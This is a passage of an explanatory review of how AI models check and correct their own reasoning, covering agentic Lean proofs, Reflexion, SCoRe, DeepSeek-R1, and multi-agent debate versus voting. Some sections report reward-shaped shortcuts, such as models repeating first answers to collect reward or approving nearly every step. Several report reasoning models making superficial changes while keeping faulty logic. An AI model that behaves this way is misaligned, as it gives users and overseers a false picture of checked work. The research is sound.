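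In August 2026, Anthropic used Lean to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had accepted Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s, so the task was to write out every step in a form that Lean could check. Dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. The result has 29,500 theorems and 13 million lines of code. For comparison, *Prove2Me* (2026) puts an earlier project of this kind, the Liquid Tensor Experiment, at about 18 months of community effort.

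Several of Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that stores each theorem as an entry in a shared graph, linked to the theorems it depends on. They used the graph as their memory, to decide what to prove next and to find results they could reuse. An entry counted as proved only if Lean had accepted its proof, whereas nothing checks the lessons in a Reflexion agent's memory.

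The agents also reviewed one another's work. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. Lean can reject a faulty proof, but it doesn't show that a statement has no proof. The platform also checked entries one at a time, so an agent could write a valid proof that relied on an unproved lemma. If the lemma was false, that work might be wasted.

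In some cases in the timeline, one review was not enough. On the last day, an agent approved a lemma that was false as written. Before anyone had tried to prove it, another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. That evening, an agent objected to a different lemma that had passed review. The reviewer rechecked its argument and found that it had cancelled a map on the wrong side of an equation, where cancelling is not valid. Less than three hours earlier, an agent had caught the same kind of slip in its own work without help.

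The timeline can't show how much the reviews contributed, because Claude chose most of the excerpts and it doesn't record how many errors the reviewers caught or missed. The evidence that the final proof is correct is that Lean and independent checking programs accepted it, and a comparison program confirmed that its final statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematics library.

Later projects have been faster or larger. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that 1,000 agents running a newer model formalized the same theorem in 30 hours. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* describes how agents at the company Axiom Math translated the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into 16 million lines of Lean. Axiom gave the agents a loose hierarchy, and they found their own tasks and worked in parallel.

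Programming teams usually have to rely on tests instead of proofs. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had 16 agents write a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a processor can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in fees, the compiler could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor. Building the kernel is a demanding test, but a compiler can pass it and still mistranslate another program.

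### Weak tests and wrong lessons

A test that sometimes accepts wrong work does more damage on hard problems than on easy ones. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer, and also accepts a wrong one with probability $f$. The loop stops at the first accepted answer, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

$$\frac{(1-p)f}{p+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose $f$ is 5%. If half the model's attempts are right, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. That share rises to about 31% if a tenth of the attempts are right, and to 83% if one in a hundred is. Making more attempts raises the chance that the checker accepts something, but doesn't reduce the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

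Reflexion made GPT-4 worse on only one programming benchmark, and weak tests explain why. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Of the programs that passed the model's own tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Of the MBPP programs that failed the tests, 59% were correct. Shinn and colleagues consider this second problem less serious, because the agent can notice that a test is faulty and keep its program. When a wrong program passes, the agent submits it without reconsidering.

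A faulty signal can also lead an agent away from a right answer. One HotPotQA question in Ozer and colleagues' experiment asked for a brewery headquartered in Escondido, California. The agent answered "Stone Brewing Co." and the grading program marked this wrong because the expected answer was "Stone Brewing". By the fifth attempt, the agent was searching for lists of breweries in Escondido, and it used up its six actions without giving an answer. On another question, the agent answered "women's interest magazines" five times, and the program rejected it each time because the expected answer included the word "fortnightly".

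Proof checkers have a similar problem. Lean can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, so people still have to check that the code states the problem they care about. That is fairly easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line, but harder for a problem in physics. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind much of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists then confirmed that the Lean code matched the actual problem, but said they did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof.

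Even with an accurate signal, the agent can write a wrong lesson. In one of Ozer and colleagues' examples, a function named `double_the_difference` was supposed to add up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. The signal correctly showed that the first version was wrong, but the agent then wrote that the function should double the difference of the elements, apparently guessing from the name, and rewrote the program to do that.

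Memory can carry such a mistake into later attempts. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* warns that stored lessons may spread early errors, especially when the model is poor at reflection or the environment is complex and partly random. Shinn and colleagues kept Reflexion's memory short to save space in the context window, but this also limits the damage because old lessons soon drop out.

Agents that use tools face a further difficulty because a tool can fail without showing an error. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 177,700 tool results from nine benchmarks, and about 14% were errors such as timeouts. An error message shows the agent that something went wrong. But Dong and colleagues argue that when a tool returns a wrong result in the expected format, a model reviewing its own failed attempt rarely questions that result.

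Their remedy is to base lessons on comparisons and then test them. Several models attempt the same task, and an analyser compares the successes with the failures and writes a rule for recovering from the error. The software then restores a failed attempt to the point just before its first mistake and lets the agent continue with the rule in its context. The attempt becomes training data only if a checker confirms that the agent completed the task. This filters out attempts in which the rule did not help, but it doesn't show that the rule diagnosed the error correctly, so the lesson about the desk lamp would have passed.

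## Reflection trained into the chain of thought

An agent that relies on a test program or proof checker needs it for every task. Reinforcement learning can instead use a checker only during training, when the software gives the model problems with known answers and rewards solutions that reach them. The trained model doesn't have the correct answers, so its checking is still intrinsic self-correction, but training has given it practice that the models in the prompting experiments lacked.

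### Rewarding a correction

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues trained Google's Gemini models to answer each problem twice. After the first answer, the software warned the model that its solution might contain an error, whether or not it did. In one problem, a number n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and the model had to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7. The trained model correctly reduced the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192 but then gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1 before multiplying, got 24, and correctly answered 3.

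Kumar and colleagues found two problems with teaching self-correction by fine-tuning a model on examples of successful corrections. First, the examples contained the original model's errors. Training changed which errors the model made, so it got better at correcting the old ones but worse at correcting its own. Second, the model tended to write the best first answer it could and then repeat it with few or no edits. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer also had this second problem, because repeating a correct first answer earns as much reward as fixing a wrong one.

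Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward only for its second answer and pays a penalty if its first answers drift from those of the original model. It can therefore earn more only by revising better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Changing a wrong answer to a right one adds $\alpha$ to the reward, and changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts $\alpha$. The table gives the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems. The last two columns show shares of all problems.

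| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

SCoRe cut the share of right answers that revision spoiled, $s$, from 30% to about 2%, but raised the share of wrong answers that revision repaired, $r$, only from about 10% to 14.5%. It mainly taught the model to leave right answers alone. The paper's headline gain of 15.6 points is the change in the accuracy difference between the second answer and the first, from −11.2 to +4.4 points, not a rise in accuracy itself.

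Training a model to give better first answers did not make it better at revising them. When Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning on single answers only, the model's accuracy fell from 61.8% on its first answers to 59.4% after it reviewed them. SCoRe's revisions also made better use of computation than additional independent solutions did. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, majority voting over independent solutions gained 7.4 points, while using half the budget to revise the other half gained 10.5.

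### Rewarding only the final answer

SCoRe still needs a second prompt to start the review. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that began to review its work within a single chain of thought. The model received one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags. Neither reward depended on checking, backtracking or the length of the chain.

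For each question, the software sampled 16 chains and scored each one relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 chains have the right format and four reach the right answer. Those four score about +1.73 and the other twelve about −0.58. Training makes the text of the four more likely and that of the twelve less likely. If chains that recheck a step are right more often than those that don't, rechecking becomes more common, even though nobody has written an example of it.

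However, the score applies to the whole chain, so a needless check in a successful chain gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Since the reward does not penalise length either, this kind of training creates little pressure to remove needless checks.

Over the course of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains grew to thousands of tokens. DeepSeek also reported a sudden increase in the word "wait" and published an example from an intermediate version of the model. The problem was to add up the real solutions of

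$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}} = x$$

for $a > 1$. The model squared both sides twice and arrived at an equation containing $x^4$. It then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returned to the original equation.

The example became known as the "aha moment", but it is weak evidence of error correction. The equation with $x^4$ was correct. In the published excerpt, the model finds no mistake, and its new attempt begins by squaring both sides again. The rise in accuracy doesn't establish error correction either, because training improved the model's ordinary problem-solving while also lengthening the chains of thought.

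R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the released model, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style before applying reinforcement learning. The human-sounding tone of R1's reflections may therefore come partly from those examples rather than from reinforcement learning alone.

### Checks after the first answer

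In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what reflection contributes by finding where the model first reached an answer in each chain. They collected 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Four of the models had learned by reinforcement learning and four by imitating other models' chains. The problems came from five mathematics datasets: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, Olympiad Bench and Math500.

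Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, read each problem and the numbered lines of the chain, and listed every line that gave a candidate answer. It only had to recognise the quantity that the question asked for, not solve the problem. A program then marked each candidate right or wrong. People checked 426 candidates from 100 chains and accepted 94% of them. Kang and colleagues counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

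More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on the easy problems of Math500 than on the hard ones of the AIME, where extra checks might seem more useful.

Kang and colleagues then tested the effect of cutting the checking short. One small classifier detected candidate answers in Qwen3-8B's chain of thought. Another used only the question to predict whether reflection was likely to correct an answer. Depending on that prediction, the software stopped the chain at the first candidate or at the third.

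| Dataset | Accuracy, full chain | Accuracy, stopped early | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 79.6% | 21.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.8% | 21.7% |
| AMC | 93.0% | 89.4% | 34.1% |
| Math500 | 97.4% | 96.0% | 37.6% |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2% | 78.4% | 19.1% |
| Average | 84.7% | 81.8% | 24.5% |

The average loss of 2.9 points raises the share of wrong answers from 15.3% to 18.2%, an increase of almost a fifth. A developer who needs to keep costs down might accept that. Someone who needs reliable answers may reasonably accept many redundant checks for the sake of a few useful corrections.

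In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found even less benefit. They divided chains into 277,534 steps and sorted them into 17 types, such as deduction, checking earlier work and identifying the cause of a failure. Many steps checked earlier work, but few identified a cause. When DeepSeek-R1 checked an answer it had already given, it fixed five wrong answers, all by changing the format. QwQ, another reasoning model, fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

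In a rare example of deeper reflection, R1 found the cause of a contradiction in its work on a geometry problem about a quadrilateral inside a triangle. The quadrilateral had an area of 288, but R1 calculated that the whole triangle had an area of only 81. It traced the contradiction to coordinates it had taken from the code for drawing the figure, which used a different scale, and started again without them. An ordinary check might have found the contradiction without showing what to change.

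Chen, Wu and colleagues tried to produce more reflection of this kind. They took 62 chains in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut each one after the first wrong answer, and added examples and instructions to identify the cause of the error, consider what would have happened under other choices, and adjust the strategy. The models then solved 43 of the 62 problems (69%).

That result shows that the models could often solve problems on which their own checks had failed. But Chen, Wu and colleagues report no comparison in which the models tried again from the same point without the instructions, so some of the 43 may be lucky second attempts. The test also included only answers known to be wrong, so it could not show how often the instructions would change right answers to wrong ones. On a set of AIME problems, R1 solved 810 of 931. At that accuracy, an instruction that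 corrected 69% of wrong answers would help only if it changed fewer than about 10% of right answers to wrong ones.

Newer models may also check their work better. For MiniMax-M2, a later reasoning model, checking steps made up a larger share of successful chains of thought than of failed ones. This was not true of the earlier models.

### What reflective examples teach

If most reflection changes nothing, it is odd that models trained on long, reflective chains do so well. Kang and colleagues investigated this by varying the amount of reflection in the training data. They selected chains in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six versions of the dataset, each cutting the chains at a different candidate answer, from the first to the sixth. Each version had 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest chains covered about half as many problems as the one with the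 shortest.

They fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on each version. Models trained on the chains cut at the sixth candidate scored about 4 points higher on average than models trained on the chains cut at the first, even though the longer chains covered fewer problems. Nearly all of the gain, 3.75 points, came from better first answers, while correction after the first answer contributed 0.3 points.

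Training on examples of successful correction did not make models better at correcting errors either. Kang and colleagues built five more datasets, varying the share of chains that turned a wrong answer into a right one from 0% to 100%. Models trained on these datasets were equally good at repairing errors, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.7 points. Reinforcement learning also did little to increase the contribution of later reflection in the two models they tested. In the smaller model, first answers improved by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflection grew by 0.1. In the larger, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points.

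Their explanation is that a reflective chain often contains several ways of solving one problem, and a model that learns from all of them solves new problems better. This fits the results, though the experiments did not separate the effect of varied methods from the effects of other features of longer chains.

*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in models with only 1 to 16 million parameters, which did multiplication and Sudoku without using natural language. Some of the models learned both to produce steps and to label each one right or wrong. In several cases this made them better at the task even with the checking switched off. Practice at checking can evidently improve a model's first attempts, so a gain from reflective training is poor evidence that the trained model corrects its errors.

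### Reflection before the first answer

Kang and colleagues' method gives little information about backtracking before the model reaches an answer, because it counts all of that text as ordinary reasoning. R1's discovery about the triangle could have saved the whole solution without appearing as a corrected answer. Several results suggest that reflection is more useful before the model reaches an answer than after.

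In *FoE* (short for "forest of errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared the first complete solution in a chain with the alternative solutions the model wrote afterwards. They traced how one error led to others and found that correcting the original error slowed the growth of new ones, while correcting only its consequences did not. They also inserted prompts telling Qwen3-8B that it had made an error early in the chain. During the first solution, the model genuinely corrected the error in 67.1% of cases. In later solutions, it refused to correct the error in 31.1% of cases and made a superficial change but kept the faulty logic in 64.2%, so it genuinely corrected only about 5%.

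Jiang and colleagues go further and argue that later solutions do more harm than good. For Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, later solutions turned a right answer wrong in 15.5% of cases and a wrong answer right in 5.4%, excluding cases in which the model was right both times. The harm was larger than the benefit in all ten combinations of model and benchmark.

This conflicts with Kang and colleagues' results for the same model and competition. When the software stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer every time, accuracy fell by 5.8 points. If the later text had been harmful overall, accuracy should have risen. The results may differ because the two papers divide the chain differently. A model may write down a tentative answer and correct it before finishing its first solution. Kang and colleagues would count the correction as reflection, while Jiang and colleagues would count it as part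 of the first solution. The stopping experiment is the better guide for deciding whether to cut a chain short, because it measured the accuracy of the final answers.

Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, offer a mathematical reason why the position of the error matters. They treat a chain as a series of attempts at a problem, with a reflection after each failure that marks one step as wrong. The model then becomes less likely to take that step again:

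$$\ell(a) = \ell_0(a) - \eta\, n(a)$$

Here $\ell_0(a)$ is the original score the model uses to compute the probability of step $a$, $n(a)$ is the number of times a reflection has marked the step, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the effect. Each mark multiplies the odds of taking the step rather than an unmarked one by $e^{-\eta}$.

If a solution has 20 steps with two options at each, there are about a million possible paths, and in this example only one is right. Ruling out one failed path leaves nearly all the others, but recognising that the first step was wrong rules out half of them. Wolf and colleagues prove that if reflection finds the earliest error often enough, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, while independent sampling can need exponentially many. In the 20-step example, if reflection finds errors only in the second half of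 the solution, the chance of getting the first step right stays the same for about the first thousand attempts.

The proof assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has already rejected, but real models often do. A distilled 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 looped this way in 83% of its failed attempts at the 2025 AIME with greedy decoding, and in 48% with sampling. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the figures were 44% and 28%.

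In another experiment on the 2025 AIME, Wolf and colleagues made a model give an answer, reopened its chain of thought with the word "Wait", let it continue for 100 or 1,000 tokens, and asked for an answer again. After each round, they sampled 20 answers to estimate the model's chance of answering correctly. This chance rose from below 0.05 to nearly 1 within a few rounds on some problems, but fell or did not change on others.

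These large gains do not necessarily contradict the finding that reflection after an answer rarely helps, because the model did not choose when to answer. It had 1,000 tokens for each answer, while the full chains that Qwen3-8B wrote for the same competition averaged about 23,000. The early answers may have been guesses made partway through the work, and Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the text after "Wait" could include further reasoning as well as reflection. When the model decides for itself when to answer, it has usually tried and rejected other approaches first, which leaves fewer mistakes for a later check to find.

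The evidence for this distinction is still indirect. A more decisive experiment would remove only the backtracking before the first answer and measure how much accuracy falls.

### How accurate the checks have to be

A model does not need to be a good checker to benefit from checking. In the procedure that Yu and colleagues analysed, the model proposes a step, labels it right or wrong, and tries again if it labelled the step wrong. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a proposed step is right, $e_-$ the probability that the model rejects a right step, and $e_+$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the model can retry as often as it likes, the probability that the step it finally accepts is right is

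$$\mu' = \frac{\mu(1-e_-)}{\mu(1-e_-)+(1-\mu)e_+}$$

A problem with $n$ steps comes out right with probability $\mu^n$ without checking and $(\mu')^n$ with it. Yu and colleagues prove that checking never lowers accuracy if and only if

$$e_- + e_+ \le 1$$

For reflection to raise accuracy, the model only has to accept right steps at a higher rate than wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, as they would be for a checker that guesses at random, accuracy stays the same.

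For example, a model that gets 90% of steps right solves a ten-step problem 35% of the time. Suppose it rejects 30% of right steps and accepts 40% of wrong ones. Then 94% of the steps it accepts are right, and it solves the problem 54% of the time.

This condition is much easier to meet than the one for prompted revision, where an accurate model can change very few right answers to wrong ones, because here every replacement has to pass the same check as the step it replaces. In a single round of prompted revision, the new answer is kept whether or not it is better than the old one.

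The guarantee also depends on unlimited retries. The expected number of proposals needed to reach a correct answer is

$$\frac{n}{\mu(1-e_-)+(1-\mu)e_+}$$

which is about 15 in the example. A checker that rejects 90% of right steps and misses only 5% of wrong ones also satisfies the condition, but needs about 105. The condition becomes stricter if a rejected attempt is a sign that the model doesn't know how to continue, since its next attempts are then less likely to be right.

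In Yu and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning made the small models reject fewer correct steps but accept more incorrect ones, so they were not better checkers overall. Rejecting correct steps wastes attempts when the budget for each problem is limited, and the easiest way to avoid that is to approve nearly everything. Large reasoning models may have learned to confirm their answers for the same reason, though Yu and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to models that reason in natural language.

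In these experiments, reinforcement learning made the models check more often when their attempts were sampled with more randomness, which gave a retry a better chance of finding something new. Backtracking to earlier steps helped with Sudoku, where a wrong grid breaks a visible rule, but not with multiplication, where finding a mistake means redoing the calculation.

### Several voices in one chain

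Some reflective chains read like a conversation, with an idea in one passage and an objection in the next. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that reasoning models work partly because of this, and that reinforcement learning rewards chains that resemble an exchange between people with different outlooks because they lead to right answers more often. As evidence, the paper reports that chains from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B show much more diversity of personality and expertise than chains from models without reasoning training.

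That comparison can't establish the cause because reasoning models differ from other models in both training and chain length, and longer chains have more room for different voices. Because training rewards the whole chain, it could also preserve a conversational style that contributes nothing to the answer. Different voices also don't have to disagree about the answer. In Kang and colleagues' data, most of what followed a first answer confirmed it. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to add or remove a dissenting passage and see whether the final answer changed.

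Even if the voices help, they differ from the participants in a multi-agent debate, whose first answers are independent. In a single chain, every objection comes from a model that has already read the proposal, and an early misreading of the problem can affect all the voices.

A model that already checks its own reasoning may also benefit less from debate with other agents. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of Qwen3-8B debated with reasoning switched on and changed their answers 2.2% to 6.1% of the time, compared with 42% to 90% for models of similar size without reasoning training. The test covered only one reasoning model and 100 questions per task, and changing answers less often helps only when the first answer is right.

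## How multi-agent debate works and what voting alone explains

A multi-agent debate begins with several agents answering independently. Their first answers can also be put to a majority vote without any debate, so researchers have to compare the debate's outcome with that vote to find out what the exchange of arguments adds.

### The original protocol

In Du and colleagues' procedure, as in the gem problem, the agents first answer separately. The software then shows each agent the others' solutions and asks for an updated answer. All the agents revise at the same time, so each works from the previous round's answers. After a set number of rounds, the software takes a majority vote over the latest answers, which usually agree by then.

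Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how long the agents disagreed. One prompt asked each agent to update its answer based on the other agents' opinions, and another told it to treat those opinions as additional advice. With the second prompt, agents kept their own solutions for longer and ended with better answers.

Most of the experiments used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds:

| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
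|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| One agent with reflection | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Each benchmark had only 100 problems, so debate's lead over voting on GSM8K was four problems. The debating agents also wrote more text than the voting ones.

Du and colleagues also found cases in which every agent started with a wrong answer and the debate still reached the right one. In one problem, Carla downloads a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When it is 40% complete, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes, and Google's Bard answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT added 40 minutes for the lost download, 20 for the restart and 100 for the full download, and correctly answered 160. No vote on the first answers could have produced 160. But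 ChatGPT might also have found its mistake on a second attempt without reading Bard's solution.

Debates sometimes ended in agreement on a wrong answer, and the agents then confidently affirmed it.

### Judges, sparse exchanges and simulated debates

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) gave the agents opposing roles. An affirmative debater answers first, then a negative debater is prompted to disagree and give its own answer. After each round, a judge model decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution. If the judge finds none after three rounds, it picks an answer from the transcript.

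One of their test questions concerns how many times a circle revolves when it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is four, though three is tempting. A single agent answered three and confirmed it on reflection. In the debate, the negative side pointed out that the trip around the larger circle adds a revolution, and the judge chose four. On 200 questions with similar traps, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with majority voting and 37.0% with debate.

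The comparison with voting may be unfair. Liang and colleagues report a sampling temperature of 0, which amounts to greedy decoding. If they also used it for the majority vote, the samples would have been nearly identical, and voting would have had little effect.

A judge can also be biased. In translation debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, a GPT-4 judge chose GPT-4's translation in 136 of 200 debates when GPT-4 argued the negative side, and in 120 of another 200 when it argued the affirmative. Liang and colleagues read this as favouritism towards the judge's own model, but GPT-4 was also the stronger translator, so it may have deserved to win. Other results suggest that more argument can make the outcome worse. Translation quality fell when they added a third and fourth debater, told the debaters to disagree on every point, or made the debate continue after the judge would have stopped it.

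*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses a less adversarial version of debate. Each debater defends an assigned answer but is also prompted to adopt valid points from the other side. The judge sees the debaters' arguments but not their private reasoning.

Other variants reduce how much text agents read. If each of $n$ agents reads all the others, every round involves $n(n-1)$ messages, which is 20 for five agents and 90 for ten. In a sparse debate, each agent reads only some of its peers. *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024) reports that this matches or beats a full exchange with much less computation. Later systems try to choose the most useful connections for each task, but *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) argues for assigning each agent distinct peers at random instead.

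In a centralised debate, one agent combines the others' responses into a new answer each round. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses a leader that first answers alone. The software consults another agent only if the token probabilities in the leader's answer suggest that the leader is uncertain. The first peer challenges the answer. If the leader is still uncertain after revising it, a second peer offers support.

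A single prompt can also simulate a debate. *Introspection of Thought Helps AI Agents* (Sun and Zeng, 2025) uses a prompt, written in a mixture of Python and English, that describes two agents, A and B. It instructs the model to reason as each in turn, criticise the other's argument, reply to the criticism and adjust, for up to ten rounds. With DeepSeek-V2.5, this raised the average score on six benchmarks to 81.3, from 74.7 when the model answered directly.

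Nothing runs this code, so the model may not follow it. As written, the loop continues for at least ten rounds even if the agents agree at once, and it never ends if they never agree. Sun and Zeng, however, describe it as stopping when the agents agree or at the tenth round. The last line is an instruction to give the result without explanation, so it is unclear how much of the debate the model writes out. Agent B's first answer comes after agent A's in the same context, so it is not independent of A's. Sun and Zeng did not compare their prompt with a debate between separate agents.

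### Taking the debate away

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much of debate's benefit comes from voting. They gave five copies of one model questions from seven benchmarks, covering arithmetic, grade-school maths, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and judgments of which of two responses is more helpful or less harmful. They then compared voting on the first answers with voting after two, three or five rounds of debate. The table shows average accuracy across the benchmarks.

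| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Full exchange, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Full exchange, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse exchange, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Sparse exchange, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Central agent, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Central agent, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote had the highest average for both models. Six of Choi and colleagues' nine debate set-ups had a lower average than the single agent when using Qwen, and the three centralised set-ups had a lower average than the single agent when using Llama, although they write that debate consistently beat the single agent.

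For Qwen, voting's lead comes entirely from the two mathematical benchmarks. Voting scored 99.0% on arithmetic and 94.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.0% and 88.7% for two rounds of debate with full exchange. On the other five, debate averaged 70.3% and voting 69.1%. For Llama, voting still led by 1.4 points on those five. On these results, voting has a large advantage in calculation and roughly ties with debate elsewhere.

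Debate and voting also performed about equally in smaller tests with stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, voting scored 94.3% and the best debate 94.0%. With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods scored within about a point of each other on most of four benchmarks. Debate beat voting, 84.2% to 82.4%, when Choi and colleagues gave the agents answering medical questions personas such as doctor and psychologist.

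Why did Du and colleagues find the opposite on GSM8K? One possible reason is the program that extracts the final answer from each response. Choi and colleagues told every agent to state its answer in a fixed format, then repeated the test with the extraction method from the earlier work:

| Method, Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K | Fixed format | Earlier extraction |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 87.1% | 66.2% |
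| Debate, 2 rounds | 88.7% | 75.3% |
| Majority vote | 94.0% | 67.0% |

With the earlier method, debate appears to beat voting by more than eight points. Many of the first answers were probably right but in a format the program couldn't read, and a second response gave the agents another chance to fix that. *The Calibration Floor* found the same problem in self-review. Du and colleagues tested a different model, so this doesn't prove that formatting produced their original gains, but it does make those gains weak evidence that the arguments helped.

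### Debate as counting

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. Let $\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}$ be agent $i$'s count for answer $k$ after round $t$. The agent gives that answer with a probability equal to its share of the total:

$$P(y_{i,t}=k) = \frac{\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}}{\sum_j \alpha_{i,t}^{(j)}}$$

These counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. When an agent reads the previous round's answers, it adds one for each:

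$$\alpha_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t-1} + c_{i,t}$$

Here $c_{i,t}$ lists how many of the agents it can see, including itself, gave each answer. Let $p_{i,t}$ be the agent's belief in the right answer, meaning that answer's share of its counts. Choi and colleagues prove that if an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{i,t} \mid \alpha_{t-1}] = p_{i,t-1}$$

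A sequence with this property is called a martingale. It can go up or down, but its expected next value equals its current value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game.

Suppose an agent has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. It then reads five answers, each right with probability 0.6. On average three are right, so its expected belief is

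$$\frac{3+3}{5+5} = 0.6$$

In a single debate, the belief rises to 0.8 if all five answers are right and falls to 0.3 if all five are wrong, but these changes balance out over many debates.

Voting over the same five answers does better than the average agent. The chance that at least three of five independent agents are right is

$$\binom{5}{3}0.6^3\,0.4^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.6^4\,0.4 + 0.6^5 \approx 0.68$$

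The theorem is about an individual agent's belief, so it doesn't show whether a vote after debate is better than a vote before it. In this example, debate slightly lowers the vote's chance of success, from 68.3% to about 66.7%. After one round, all five agents have read the same answers and share the same belief, somewhere between 0.3 and 0.8, and the 66.7% is an average over those possible beliefs. The average agent is as accurate as before, but the agents now tend to be wrong together, which makes a vote less useful.

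Choi and colleagues also prove that a vote's chance of success approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, as long as the right answer is the most likely one. Their guarantee is weak for small groups. If each agent is right with probability $p > 1/2$, the lower bound for $N$ agents is $1-e^{-2N(p-1/2)^2}$. With five agents and $p = 0.6$, the bound is 9.5%, but the vote's actual chance of success is 68%.

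The martingale condition holds when identical agents all read one another, and when an agent rereads only its own answers, so in this model self-review doesn't change the expected belief either. The condition can fail in a sparse debate. Suppose four agents in a ring each read themselves and their two neighbours, all start with counts of 1 and 1, and only the first agent answers correctly. After the update, the agent opposite the first has a belief of 1/5 in the correct answer, and the other three have 2/5. In the next round, the opposite agent's belief will rise on average, because its neighbours are more likely to be right than it is. Its neighbours' beliefs will fall on average, and the expected group average will stay the same.

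### Testing the theorem against the data

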